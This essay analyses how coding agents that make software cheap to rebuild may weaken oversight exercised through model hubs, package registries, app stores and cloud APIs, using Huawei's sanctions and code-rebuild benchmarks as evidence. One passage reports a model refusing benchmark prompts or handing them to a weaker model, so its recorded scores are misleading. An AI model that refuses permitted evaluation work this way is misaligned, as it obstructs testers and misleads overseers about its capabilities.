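# Oversight through model hubs, package registries, app stores and cloud APIs when AI makes software cheap to rebuild

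## Software intermediaries as points of control

Software intermediaries are companies and organisations that stand between the people who make software and those who use it. Some store it, some deliver it to users' machines, some run it on their own computers, and some collect the payments. Governments, courts and companies that want to stop or shape a particular use of software often target these intermediaries, because there are far fewer of them than users.

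The sale of counterfeit goods is an early example of control through intermediaries. In January 2012 millions of people joined an "Internet blackout" to protest the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill before the US Congress. The bill failed, but controversial parts of it took effect anyway through non-binding agreements. In *Internet Firms as Global Regulators*, Natasha Tusikov documents how officials from the United States, Britain and the European Commission pressed internet firms into these agreements, which target sellers of counterfeits. Her companion chapter, *Revenue Chokepoints*, describes what the firms do under the agreements, although no statute obliged them to act. PayPal, Visa and MasterCard withdraw their payment services from offending websites, and Google, Yahoo and Microsoft withdraw their advertising.

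An intermediary is a company or other body that stands between the maker of software and its users and can refuse to serve either. A chokepoint is a service or resource that many people must use, so whoever controls it has power over them. An oversight lever is an action that lets someone observe, stop, delay or set conditions on a use of software or AI. Visa is an intermediary between a website and its customers. It is also a chokepoint, since few shops can stay in business without card payments, and ending a shop's account is the lever. Many intermediaries are not chokepoints. For example, if a small web-hosting company turns a customer away, the customer can move to another host the same day.

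### Five kinds of service

A model hub is a website that stores and distributes trained AI models. A developer uploads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) with a description and a licence, and other people download them. A model that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run is called an open-weight model. Hugging Face runs the largest hub, which *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls "the de facto distribution hub for open-weight AI". Civitai runs a smaller one, mostly for image generators. A hub's operator can refuse an upload, take a model down, or make people apply before they download it. The operator also has its own reasons to check what it hosts. In February 2024, researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

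Programmers' tools use package registries more than programmers do. When a developer adds a ready-made component to a project, a tool on the developer's machine fetches it from the registry, along with every other component it depends on, directly or indirectly. Microsoft's GitHub runs npm, the registry for JavaScript, and the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, the one for Python. Cesarano and Monperrus traced these dependencies in 48 widely used open-source AI projects. The projects name 4,664 components directly, and following the chain led to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. A registry can refuse an account, a name or a release, and can withdraw a release that turns out to be harmful, though perhaps not before people install it. Early in 2026 attackers published a tampered version of LiteLLM, a component that connects programs to AI models, and it stole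 cloud passwords and keys from the people who installed it.

A code host stores and publishes source code, the text that programmers write, and the history of every change to it. GitHub is the largest, and GitLab is its best-known rival. Programmers use a code host to read, discuss and change a program, while their tools install it from a registry. The same project is usually on both. The host can remove a project, suspend an account or block access from a country.

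Phone users install programs from app stores. Apple and Google run the two main stores and also make the phones' operating systems, so a refusal from either restricts a developer more than a refusal from an ordinary shop would. Both companies review apps before listing them and can reject an update, delist an app or expel its developer. A witness before Canada's parliament called such large firms "de facto private regulators" and cited the two app stores' commission fees as an example, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

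An API is a fixed set of requests by which one program uses another, often over the internet and with an account. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to AI models this way, and the models stay on the provider's machines. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) explains that providers withhold the weights to protect them as property, so a customer that wants a version adapted to its own field uploads its data and pays for both the adapting and each use. A cloud provider can therefore restrict use more precisely than a model hub, package registry or app store can. It can close an account, block a single request, slow a customer down, or decline to serve a region.

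### Observing, excluding and setting conditions

Google's cloud platform for AI, Vertex AI, shows how an intermediary can observe customers, impose conditions on them and exclude them. Google resells Anthropic's Claude models there. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four large vendors and found that Google keeps customers' prompts and the models' responses for 60 days for certain powerful models, regardless of the model maker's own retention policy. As a condition of using the service, Google runs its own detector for child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Claude, in addition to Anthropic's filters. Google can also revoke a customer's access without asking anyone. Other conditions an intermediary can impose include an identity check, a spending cap, or a review that holds a product back for some weeks. Such a delay is a modest power, but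 it may be enough if the purpose is to give someone time to prepare.

These powers work against each other. Once a platform expels a customer, it can no longer observe what that customer does, and the same activity may move to a service that keeps no logs. This is called displacement. Expulsion still creates friction for people who get around it, because the detour takes time, money and skill. Alternatives also limit the conditions a platform can set, since a customer will accept an identity check only as long as the service is worth more than the best alternative without one. All these powers can therefore weaken at once when alternatives require less time, money and skill. Observation may weaken first, because people who would never have done anything to get expelled may still prefer not to be watched.

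### Theories of the gatekeeper and the central node

Legal scholars studied the problem long before app stores existed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from but might be able to prevent. The standard cases were lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud, and lawmakers were then considering penalties for employers who hired illegal immigrants. Unlike a whistleblower, who reports misconduct, a gatekeeper stops it by refusing to take part. But an accountant's refusal to sign stops a fraudulent share sale only if the client cannot find another accountant who will.

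Tusikov applied the idea to the internet. She described the firms in the counterfeiting agreements as global regulators in their own right, or "macro-intermediaries", which appealed to governments and rights holders as a way to police a wide range of problems. These firms had also gone from removing advertisements for fake handbags to disabling whole websites. Tusikov's book *Chokepoints* separately examines firms that control a site's revenue, firms that control access to it, and firms that run marketplaces. The book presents payment firms as especially powerful, though their power has little to do with software. A website that loses Visa, MasterCard and PayPal has trouble replacing them because those companies hold so much of the market.

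The main text in international relations is *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). It draws on standard models of networks to argue that globalisation concentrates power, rather than scattering it as many people had expected, because many networks grow lopsided, with a few nodes far better connected than the rest. A state can exploit such a node if it has effective jurisdiction over it and if its own institutions and norms allow it to. The state can then gather valuable information from what passes through the node (the "panopticon effect") and deny adversaries the use of the network (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments, and found the pattern they expected. They also acknowledged that overuse of these tools and the targets' responses could cause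 problems.

Their two effects closely match observation and exclusion. Nearly all the operators named above are American, so the United States meets the condition about jurisdiction for most of these services and other states mostly do not. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the phenomenon as a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". The word "contained" matters because the advantage shrinks once the others can leave the system without losing too much, and a government that has used the advantage often will have given them a reason to leave.

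### The price of a substitute

Users of software services used to face a further obstacle to leaving. A group that lost access to a code host or an app store could not simply build another, because that took a funded team and years of work. The software researcher Geoffrey Litt, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), observed that the software industry grew up around the assumption that "code is expensive", so it made sense to develop a program centrally and distribute copies at almost no extra cost. If code became a hundred times cheaper, he wrote, building software would often make more sense than buying it, and people would own their tools instead of renting the same ones as everyone else.

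Litt was thinking of ordinary users, not sanctions or takedowns. The inference still applies, because a customer who builds a replacement leaves the intermediary whether they do so because it is cheap or because they were expelled. The supposition has also become much less hypothetical. Coding agents, AI models that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help, now write much of the world's new software. They are also good at reimplementation, which means writing new code that behaves like an existing program without copying its source.

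How much this weakens a lever depends on the code share, the fraction of the total cost of replacing a service that is spent writing its software. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 392 million lines of code in 48 projects, but all the projects are open source, so anyone may already copy the code for free. A newcomer would still lack storage and bandwidth, people to answer abuse reports at night, a reputation and, above all, the existing users. Litt only supposed the hundredfold figure, so measured rebuilds are a better guide to how much agents reduce the cost of writing the software.

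### Is chokepoint control of AI already weakening?

In a 2026 article on the "efficiency shock" in AI governance, summarised by Ansari, Lee Alexander argues that highly capable open-weight models have made control through computing chokepoints partly obsolete, because people no longer need a handful of cloud companies to use a strong model. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a running model, and judged that ten could serve as primary levers for cloud platforms, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for a group of states under a treaty and one for industry bodies acting voluntarily. All ten become ineffective when the model runs on the user's own hardware. The exact counts deserve little weight because they rest on one person's coding of the vendors' documents, but the distinction between use through a platform and use outside one seems solid.

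Alexander's argument depends on copying, and it would hold even if code were still expensive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Open weights threaten control over the models themselves, in addition to the threat that cheap code poses to the services that distribute them. The two threats can reinforce each other, since a model that anyone can copy needs only a simple service to distribute it.

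Open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptics rated it about level with the best publicly available models from early that year. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to whichever model they choose, according to Lawfare. A writer at Just Security concludes that denying China access through chokepoints is a strategy for "a world that no longer exists".

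The OpenRouter figure is weaker support than it looks because OpenRouter is itself an intermediary, and every request in that 61 percent passed through it. The users were free to run the models at home but paid a central service to do it for them. The figure reflects what people prefer when access through such services is unrestricted, and is little evidence of how many would or could run the models themselves if it were restricted. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without controls on hardware merely displaces the risk, but also grants that restrictions are not always counterproductive and that hardware controls could entrench a dominant vendor.

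The organisations behind AI remain highly concentrated. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers, ran web searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, and had a language model extract every business relationship from more than 13,000 documents. They measured how unevenly these relationships are distributed among companies. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when every company has the same number of relationships and 1 when a single company has them all. The last column gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, so a low number means a few companies dominate.

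| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties overall. Hugging Face, a model hub, ranks lower but has a wide reach for its number of ties. In the part of the network where one organisation supplies another, Hugging Face has 140 ties and Anthropic has 236, yet 942 organisations are within two steps downstream of Hugging Face, compared with 924 for Anthropic.

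Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, but this depends on the measure. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top tenth have both trended upward since late 2023. By their account, the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which means the very largest companies dominate slightly less. Both can be true if many small newcomers have joined with one or two ties each. The gap between the top tenth and the rest has widened, but the few largest companies have not necessarily increased their lead.

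More seriously, the map counts all reported relationships equally, so a partnership announced in a press release weighs as much as a contract that a company could not survive without, though Cen and colleagues suspect that weighting by revenue would show still more concentration. The map also provides little information about package registries or app stores, because the search began from model providers. Even a perfect map of which organizations are central would not show how hard each one is to replace. Makers of advanced chips are among the hardest, since only a few factories make those chips and coding agents cannot build more factories, while a website that lists files may be among the easiest.

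The European Union's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on the largest platforms. The National Law Review lists the factors for identifying them, which include the number of businesses that depend on a platform, network effects, data advantages, scale, and user lock-in. The cost of writing the platform's software is not among those factors. For some services, though, that cost may have mattered more than people noticed, because it kept rivals from appearing and so let users concentrate on one platform. It is therefore an open question which oversight levers held because code was expensive and which held for other reasons.

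## Finding what a lever depends on

To judge whether a lever will still work once software is easy to rebuild, we first need to state exactly what it does and to whom. In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese phone maker Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign firms that American companies may not supply without a licence. Many people remember this as cutting Huawei off from Android, but the effect on its phone software was narrower. According to Elsas-Nicolle, Li and Verboven, in *Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions?*, Huawei could still use the bare version of Android, which is open source. It lost the right to preinstall Google Mobile Services, the bundle that includes the Play Store, Maps, YouTube and Gmail, on new models. Older models kept the bundle and continued to receive updates. Huawei also had little to lose in China, where the authorities already blocked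 some of Google's services.

A useful description of a lever names who operates it, what they do, whom it affects and what those people can still do afterwards. "Huawei loses Android" is too vague, because Huawei could get a substitute operating system for free, while the app store and the Google services that other companies' apps rely on were hard to replace. Similarly, when a registry withdraws a package, people can no longer download it, but the copies they already have keep working.

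### What a replacement would need

The next step is to list everything someone would need to restore what the lever took away. Eight items cover most software services.

| A replacement needs | For example | What coding agents contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program behind a registry or app store | Most of it |
| Stored content | The packages, models or apps on offer | Rewritten versions of some items, though copying is cheaper where the licence allows it |
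| Running hardware | Servers, storage, bandwidth | Almost nothing |
| Users | People who publish and people who download | Very little |
| Trust | Signing keys, a reputation, security review | Help with review, but no reputation |
| Default placement | A store that comes preinstalled on a phone | Nothing |
| Payment | A way to charge customers and pay developers | The checkout page, but not the account with the card company |
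| A legal home | A country whose law lets the service operate | Nothing |

(Signing keys are secret numbers with which a publisher marks its software, so that a device can check where a program came from.)

In *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), published by the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, the people who run package registries list ten jobs they do, including managing publishers' identities, settling who owns a name, quarantining malicious packages, keeping the service up and providing legal support. The registries spend millions of dollars a year on bandwidth, infrastructure and labour, and depend heavily on donations and volunteers, so a replacement would have to find donors or customers too. The post is an appeal for funding, so its writers have a reason to overstate the work, but all ten jobs look real.

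How much of the list applies also depends on who is leaving. Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What's Left To Sell?* describes a 70-person electronics firm in Hong Kong whose managing director had Claude interview the HR manager for two hours and then had agents build a new HR system in 48 hours. The firm needed little besides code, because it already had the staff and the records, and no outsider had to trust the result. Forrester contrasts this with Workday, whose HR software contains compliance rules that satisfy auditors in 30 jurisdictions. Code would be a much smaller part of replacing Workday for its customers. Similarly, a company that only wants packages for its own programmers needs far less than someone who wants to replace PyPI for everybody.

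### Five routes of erosion

Someone refused by a hub, registry or store can write a replacement. Coding agents make this option, listed in the first row of the table, cheap, but they mostly don't change the cost of the other seven.

Rewriting the removed item is a smaller job that leaves the service in place. Someone has an agent write a new program that does what the removed one did, and the operator has to make a new decision about it because its name and code are different. Agents have made this much easier for ordinary software. They have changed little for AI models, because training new weights still takes chips and data, and anyone who kept a copy of a removed model could upload it again even before agents existed.

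Generating a function on the spot is the route that depends most on AI. A programmer who needs one small capability has an agent write it inside the project, so there is no download for a registry to observe or block. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) describes a research team that needed a converter and began by comparing packages, then considered having an agent write one locally, even though the existing package was well written. The paper limits the lesson to cases where the needed behaviour is "bounded and testable". *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* reports that, after the attack on LiteLLM, the AI researcher similarly advised letting a model reproduce simple functions instead of importing a large library for them.

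How often this happens is less clear. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that agents proposed. The agents imported libraries in 29.5 percent of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3 percent. An agent working on an existing project can often use the libraries already there, so the gap isn't evidence that agents write everything themselves. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned experiment that had not yet produced results. It was motivated by the opposite concern, that agents add outside packages without being asked.

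Coding agents were still choosing packages from registries in November 2026. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool, tested with the recent models Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, that checks the registry whenever an agent declares a dependency and blocks the declaration if the version is out of date. So registries keep much of their traffic for now, and someone can now also enforce rules about packages through the coding agent. When an agent running on a provider's machines writes a function instead of downloading a package, the provider can see the request, so some of the power to observe moves from the registry to the model's host.

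Switching to an existing rival was easy before AI and still is. Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues estimate that Huawei's lost customers went mainly to other Android phones, notably Samsung's and Xiaomi's. Those customers did not have to write any software. An agent can save a developer some of the effort of converting a project to suit a different host, but people were already making that move.

Unlike the other routes, flooding reviewers with submissions weakens the lever without anyone leaving the platform, because the people who check submissions cannot keep up. Agents add greatly to this problem because they reduce the work of producing a plausible package, while a careful human check takes as long as before. PyPI gained 130,000 new packages in 2025, or about 356 a day, and OpenSSF puts the rate in 2026 at nearly 900 a day. OpenSSF attributes the growth to AI and says it is pushing registry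 management "beyond the scale of human action or oversight". Much of this volume must be legitimate work, and the figures do not show how many harmful packages got through because reviewers were busy.

An operator can often use its own records to tell these routes apart. A growing review queue suggests flooding. If downloads of a small utility fall and no rival gains them, a likely explanation is that people are using generated code instead. If users have moved to a rebuilt service or an existing rival, someone can usually count them there.

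### The code-share formula

Let the old cost of a replacement be 1, and let *s* be its code share. If AI makes coding *k* times cheaper, the code part falls from *s* to *s/k* and the remaining 1 − *s* stays where it was. The new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is

1 − *s* + *s/k*

This section uses Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a program when only one part of it runs faster. The shares below are illustrative and do not come from any real service.

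| Code share *s* | Cost left if coding is 10 times cheaper | Cost left if coding is 100 times cheaper | Floor (free code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 90.1% | 90% |

The last column is 1 − *s*, and better coding models can't reduce the cost below it. Most of the saving comes early. With a code share of 0.9, a hundredfold cut in the cost of code leaves it as only about 8 percent of the remaining bill, so a further tenfold improvement would hardly change the total. Anyone judging whether a lever will still work over the next few years should therefore put more effort into estimating *s* than into forecasting *k*.

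The formula assumes that AI does not change the other costs, which is only roughly true. For example, AI may make abuse reports cheaper to answer but make review more expensive by greatly increasing the number of submissions. The formula also assumes that every item can be bought, and some cannot. If Google will not certify a phone, or no suitable country will host a service, the replacement fails however little the code cost. It makes sense to look for such items before doing any arithmetic. The formula works for time as well as money, but the answers can differ, because a team that finishes its code in a week may still wait two years for users.

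### Cost per user

One person can rebuild something and give it to everyone else. If the rebuild costs *F*, *N* people share it, and each of them costs *c* to serve, the cost per user is

*F/N* + *c*

Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* reports $1,100 in AI fees for rebuilding a web framework. Split among 1,000 users, an illustrative number, that comes to $1.10 each plus the running cost *c*, which covers hosting, security fixes and keeping up with changes to the original.

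Suppose the same job once cost $110,000, a hundred times as much. In a group of ten, each person would have paid $11,000 then and would pay $110 now. Split among a million users, the old price would have been 11 cents each, and the saving to them is trivial. Code was never expensive per person for very large groups, so some other obstacle must have kept them from moving. Cheap code matters most to small groups that could not have raised the money before.

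When a skilled person publishes a rebuild, others can use it without having that skill, so the number of people who could write a replacement is a poor guide to the number who could use one. Users still have to hear of the replacement, trust it and install it. If many do, it acquires an operator, a host and perhaps a payment account, any of which may give a government or company a new way to intervene.

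### What the other parts cost Huawei

Huawei began to replace Google's services years before coding agents were of much use, so its experience gives a baseline for the parts of a replacement that are not code. In September 2019, the company set aside $1 billion to develop, market and grow Huawei Mobile Services, its substitute for Google's bundle (Techweez, 2019). An early 2020 report from the newspaper Der Standard, carried in the forum post *Could Huawei ban from Google ecosystem be a good news for /e/?*, gives $3 billion for developing the services in 2020 alone, with about 4,000 developers at work, and another $1 billion for marketing them outside China. Huawei also offered British and Irish developers £20 million to build apps for its store and took 15 percent of their revenue instead of the usual 30, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Offers Developers $26 Million to Build Apps*.

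If the whole $3 billion counts as code and the $1 billion for marketing as everything else, the code share is 0.75, and a hundredfold cut in coding costs would have reduced the $4 billion total to roughly $1.03 billion. This probably overstates the saving from AI, because the $3 billion likely also paid for servers and content.

Despite the money, Huawei's share of the European market fell from 23.2 percent in 2019 to 2.43 percent in March 2025. Losing Google's services was one cause, but Huawei also lost its supply of 5G chips and some of its reputation. To separate the effects, Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues fitted a model of demand to phone sales in the United States and 26 European countries. In the model, buyers value Google's services at an average of $55.90 a phone. Removing only those services cuts sales by 25.6 percent for Huawei and 35.5 percent for its sister brand Honor, and reduces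 their combined profit by $1.29 billion over five quarters.

Some of the damage came while the Huawei phones on sale still had all of Google's services. Less than three weeks after the announcement, an analyst told the South China Morning Post that demand in Europe had "dropped off a cliff" because people feared that their phones would lose features or support. Sales of premium Huawei phones in France fell by about a fifth in the first week. Better code would not have prevented this loss of trust.

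The studies differ about how quickly the lever worked. *Threats, Bans, and Competition* (Elsas-Nicolle, 2025) found that Huawei held its European market share in the short term and fell sharply only after 2021, when it moved to its own operating system, HarmonyOS, amid supply problems. The later joint paper found that sales fell 74.1 percent within about a year relative to other Chinese brands, which were growing. Huawei and Honor's own quarterly sales fell 30 percent, from 10.6 million phones to 7.4 million. The 30 percent figure better measures Huawei's own loss, so the lever seems to have worked within a year but taken several more to have its full effect.

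Honor recovered without new software. Huawei sold the brand in November 2020, which released it from the sanctions, and Honor phones shipped with Google's services again from 2021. Honor's European share had dropped from 7 percent to 0.5 percent, but by early 2024 it had risen to 4 percent. Only the owner had changed, which falls under the legal home in the list of eight items.

Huawei did better at home, where it had 44.1 percent of the market in 2020. In October 2024 it launched a version of HarmonyOS that shares no code with Android, so developers had to rebuild every app for it. According to Global Times, Huawei spent 6 billion yuan ($851 million) a year to encourage them. Huawei needed only some of the world's apps, and ABI Research's *HarmonyOS* describes a focus on the 5,000 most important Chinese ones. TechCentral's *Huawei aims for 100 000 apps on HarmonyOS* (2024) reported more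 than 15,000 apps that November and a target of 100,000 "in the coming months". Huawei reached the target about 21 months later, in August 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei says HarmonyOS native apps top 100,000* (2026).

Users came slowly at first. Gizmochina (2025) reported that the new HarmonyOS was on 27 million devices by December 2025, and that Huawei called this number its "survival line", the minimum it needed to keep developers interested. Xinhua (2026) reported more than 100 million devices in November 2026, about 25 months after the launch.

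Part of Huawei's spending on content paid for coding by outside developers. Fortune's *Huawei debuts ‘long-awaited’ new smartphone, complete with a homegrown chip and OS* (2024) mentions a Chinese agency that quoted 2 million yuan ($275,500) to adapt one foreign app to the new system. If AI agents cut that price a hundredfold, to about $2,800, many more developers might consider it worthwhile to adapt their apps for a small market. An estimate of the code share should therefore include the code that outside developers have to write as well as the service's own code.

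### Common mistakes

One mistake is to consider only the code and overlook the users. *When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026) cites an open-source copy of Photoshop, written largely by AI agents, whose makers rate it at about 76 percent for breadth of features but only 46 percent for readiness for professional work. Even a finished copy would still have to attract users. Huawei had a working app store and, by its own count, 570 million monthly users of its mobile services in 2019. It still lost the European market, in part because many apps Europeans wanted did not work without Google's support.

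Another mistake is to treat a determined expert and a casual user alike. Wccftech remarked that the lack of Google's services was "strictly speaking" not much of a problem, since an owner with some skill could manage without the preinstalled versions. Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues are less optimistic, noting that owners could not simply add the Play Store themselves because Google certifies each type of device. Either way, there were too few experts to save Huawei's sales. That is enough when a lever is meant to reduce what the public buys, but its effect on a small, capable group has to be estimated separately, based on that group's skills. Coding agents may now give some casual users abilities that once took an expert.

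People also blame AI for bypasses that predate it. An analyst can avoid this mistake by finding the earliest case of the same bypass and checking what it required. Huawei sold Honor in 2020, and people were copying files to new hosts long before that. HarmonyOS is harder to classify. It gained more than 70 million of its 100 million devices after December 2025, when developers had capable agents to help them rebuild their apps, but Huawei had been working on the system since 2019 and paying developers for years. Estimating how much AI contributed to that growth would require knowing how the developers wrote those apps.

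## Estimating what it costs to rebuild the software

Using the code-share formula requires a better value for *k*, the factor by which code gets cheaper, than Litt's supposed hundredfold. Researchers have tried to measure the saving by having an agent rebuild a real program from scratch and recording how often it succeeds and what each attempt costs. The results range from near-perfect copies to total failure, and in one case the same model produced both. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the agents were given to work with, and anyone replacing a real service will have only some of those aids.

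### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Epoch AI, a research group, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave their agents the most generous conditions. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs, which include Unix utilities, language interpreters and tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent can run the original with any input and see the output, but it cannot read the source code or go online. It also gets the documentation and a set of example tests, which it can run as often as it likes. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34 percent of the tests so that an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers. The rebuild succeeds only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, including the hidden ones.

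Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one for a rarely used date annotation command, so they narrowly miss the strict definition of success.

If an engineer costs $4,000 a week, an illustrative figure, the human version would cost between $8,000 and $68,000, which makes the agent roughly 30 to 270 times cheaper. Litt's hundredfold figure falls inside that range. In calendar time the agent was about 24 to 200 times faster. The ranges are wide because the human's time was estimated by judgement rather than measured. They also describe a job that went well, and a fair estimate has to include jobs that don't. A single attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode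 tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked on it for 19 days without human help.

Epoch AI says that MirrorCode is "not fully solved". Its current leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and keeps the 15 medium and large ones. Agents must rebuild each in two languages, usually Go, which is common, and Ada, which is rare. They get three attempts at each, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.)

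*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a very similar task, but the results were very different. The 200 open-source programs ranged from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter and the video software FFmpeg. The agents again had the documentation and a copy of the program that they could run but not read. None of the nine models tested, including Opus 4.7, fully rebuilt a single program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs.

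Size does not explain the difference, since the median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree. Spending may explain some of it. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program in ProgramBench, about a sixty-sixth of what it cost on gotree. Yang, Lieret and colleagues limited each attempt to six hours and 1,000 steps, but Opus 4.7 averaged only 93 calls, so the step limit can seldom have stopped it, and it usually submitted its work early.

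The tests probably explain why. In MirrorCode, an agent can run about two thirds of the tests, and any failures show that work remains. In ProgramBench, the agent never sees a test, so it has to think of every behaviour worth checking, and once its own checks pass, it has no sign that anything is missing.

The pass threshold matters too. Both benchmarks formally require a perfect score, but Epoch AI presents gotree as a near-perfect success, while Yang, Lieret and colleagues would have counted it as unresolved. The median ProgramBench program has 770 tests. If a rebuild had an independent 99 percent chance of passing each test, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 tries. At 99.9 percent per test, it would pass them all 46 percent of the time. Real failures cluster, so the true odds are better, but with a strict threshold a small improvement in quality can still cause a sudden jump in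 the score.

The right threshold depends on the program. A compression tool that corrupts one file in a thousand is useless, but few gotree users would notice the faulty date command. Someone judging a lever should ask how good a replacement has to be for the people who would use it.

Newer models do better on ProgramBench. Vals AI's results page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) appears to put that model at 7 percent, third among 66 models. The 7 percent seems to be a share of programs rather than an average share of tests passed, because the 1.81-point margin beside it matches 14 successes in 200.

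Scores for the strongest models can be hard to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened 100 percent of the time on ProgramBench, so a score listed for Fable 5 may really belong to Opus 4.8. Such restrictions also let the company behind a hosted model decline this kind of work, which makes a rebuild harder for anyone who depends on that model.

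The benchmark has faults. The company Vetto audited it and published a 50-program alternative, *ProgramBench Vetted*, with stricter controls for duplicated tests, faulty environments and ways to game the score, though Vetto has an interest in its own version looking better. Duplicated tests distort partial scores much more than they distort the number of perfect rebuilds, which was zero.

### Building from a written specification

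Someone who has lost access to a program may have only a description of it. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can rebuild software from that starting point. It turns 17 open-source projects into written requirements, with a second document that specifies the names and inputs of the commands and functions. The agent gets those documents, an empty folder and two hours to rebuild the program. To succeed, it must pass every acceptance test without seeing the tests or the original program.

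The table shows five of the 18 tested combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. The last column gives the total cost, including failed attempts, divided by the number of projects solved.

| Model and harness | Solved (of 17) | Total cost | Cost per solved project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15 | $80.57 | $5.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 14 | $195.69 | $13.98 |
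| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 9 | $16.48 | $1.83 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode | 7 | $3.36 | $0.48 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 5 | $84.59 | $16.92 |

The cheap models mostly solved the easier projects, so DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 48 cents is not the price of rebuilding any of the ten projects it failed. Even so, the code for a component of this size with a good specification is already practically free. The open-weight model Kimi K3 solved a third as many projects as GPT-6 Astra for slightly more money, so a group that has to avoid hosted models would still get much worse results.

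Many of the failed runs came close to passing. GPT-6 Astra's two failed projects passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Across all the combinations, 121 runs submitted work that failed at least one test, and 95 of those passed 90 percent or more of their tests. Another 51 runs produced no complete result, mostly because they ran out of time or never submitted anything. The harness also made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 projects in Codex and 12 in OpenCode, though some of that gap may be luck because each combination had only one run per project.

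### Memorised source code

All the programs in MirrorCode, ProgramBench and Zero2Repo are open source, and the models have probably seen much of the code in training. Recalling a program's code is easier than rebuilding the program, so the measured costs might be a poor guide to the cost of rebuilding software whose code was never public, such as the systems behind an app store.

Epoch AI replies that it screened its programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that didn't. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but can't rule out that it helped. Vetto adds that a model may have seen a program's code without being able to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on a fact in one direction often can't produce it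 in the other.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried a more direct check by making agents write in a different language from the original, which should make recalled code less useful. The scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell noticeably, all three GPT models improved by 4.2 percent, and the rest barely changed. These results are consistent with recall helping only some models, but they aren't clear evidence of it, because the rule also led more agents to use Python. Some models may be better at Python than at the language they would have chosen.

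For the first 11 projects in Zero2Repo, Yang, Shi and colleagues deliberately chose famous software that models had very likely seen. The other six are more obscure. Adding up the scores for each project gives 100 successes in 198 runs on the famous ones (51 percent) and 34 in 108 on the others (31 percent). Memorisation could cause this gap, but so could harder projects, and no combination succeeded on one of the six, a navigation filter. The best combination succeeded on 10 of the 11 famous projects and 5 of the 6 obscure ones, a much smaller gap. So memory may matter less as models get stronger, though six projects are too few to be confident.

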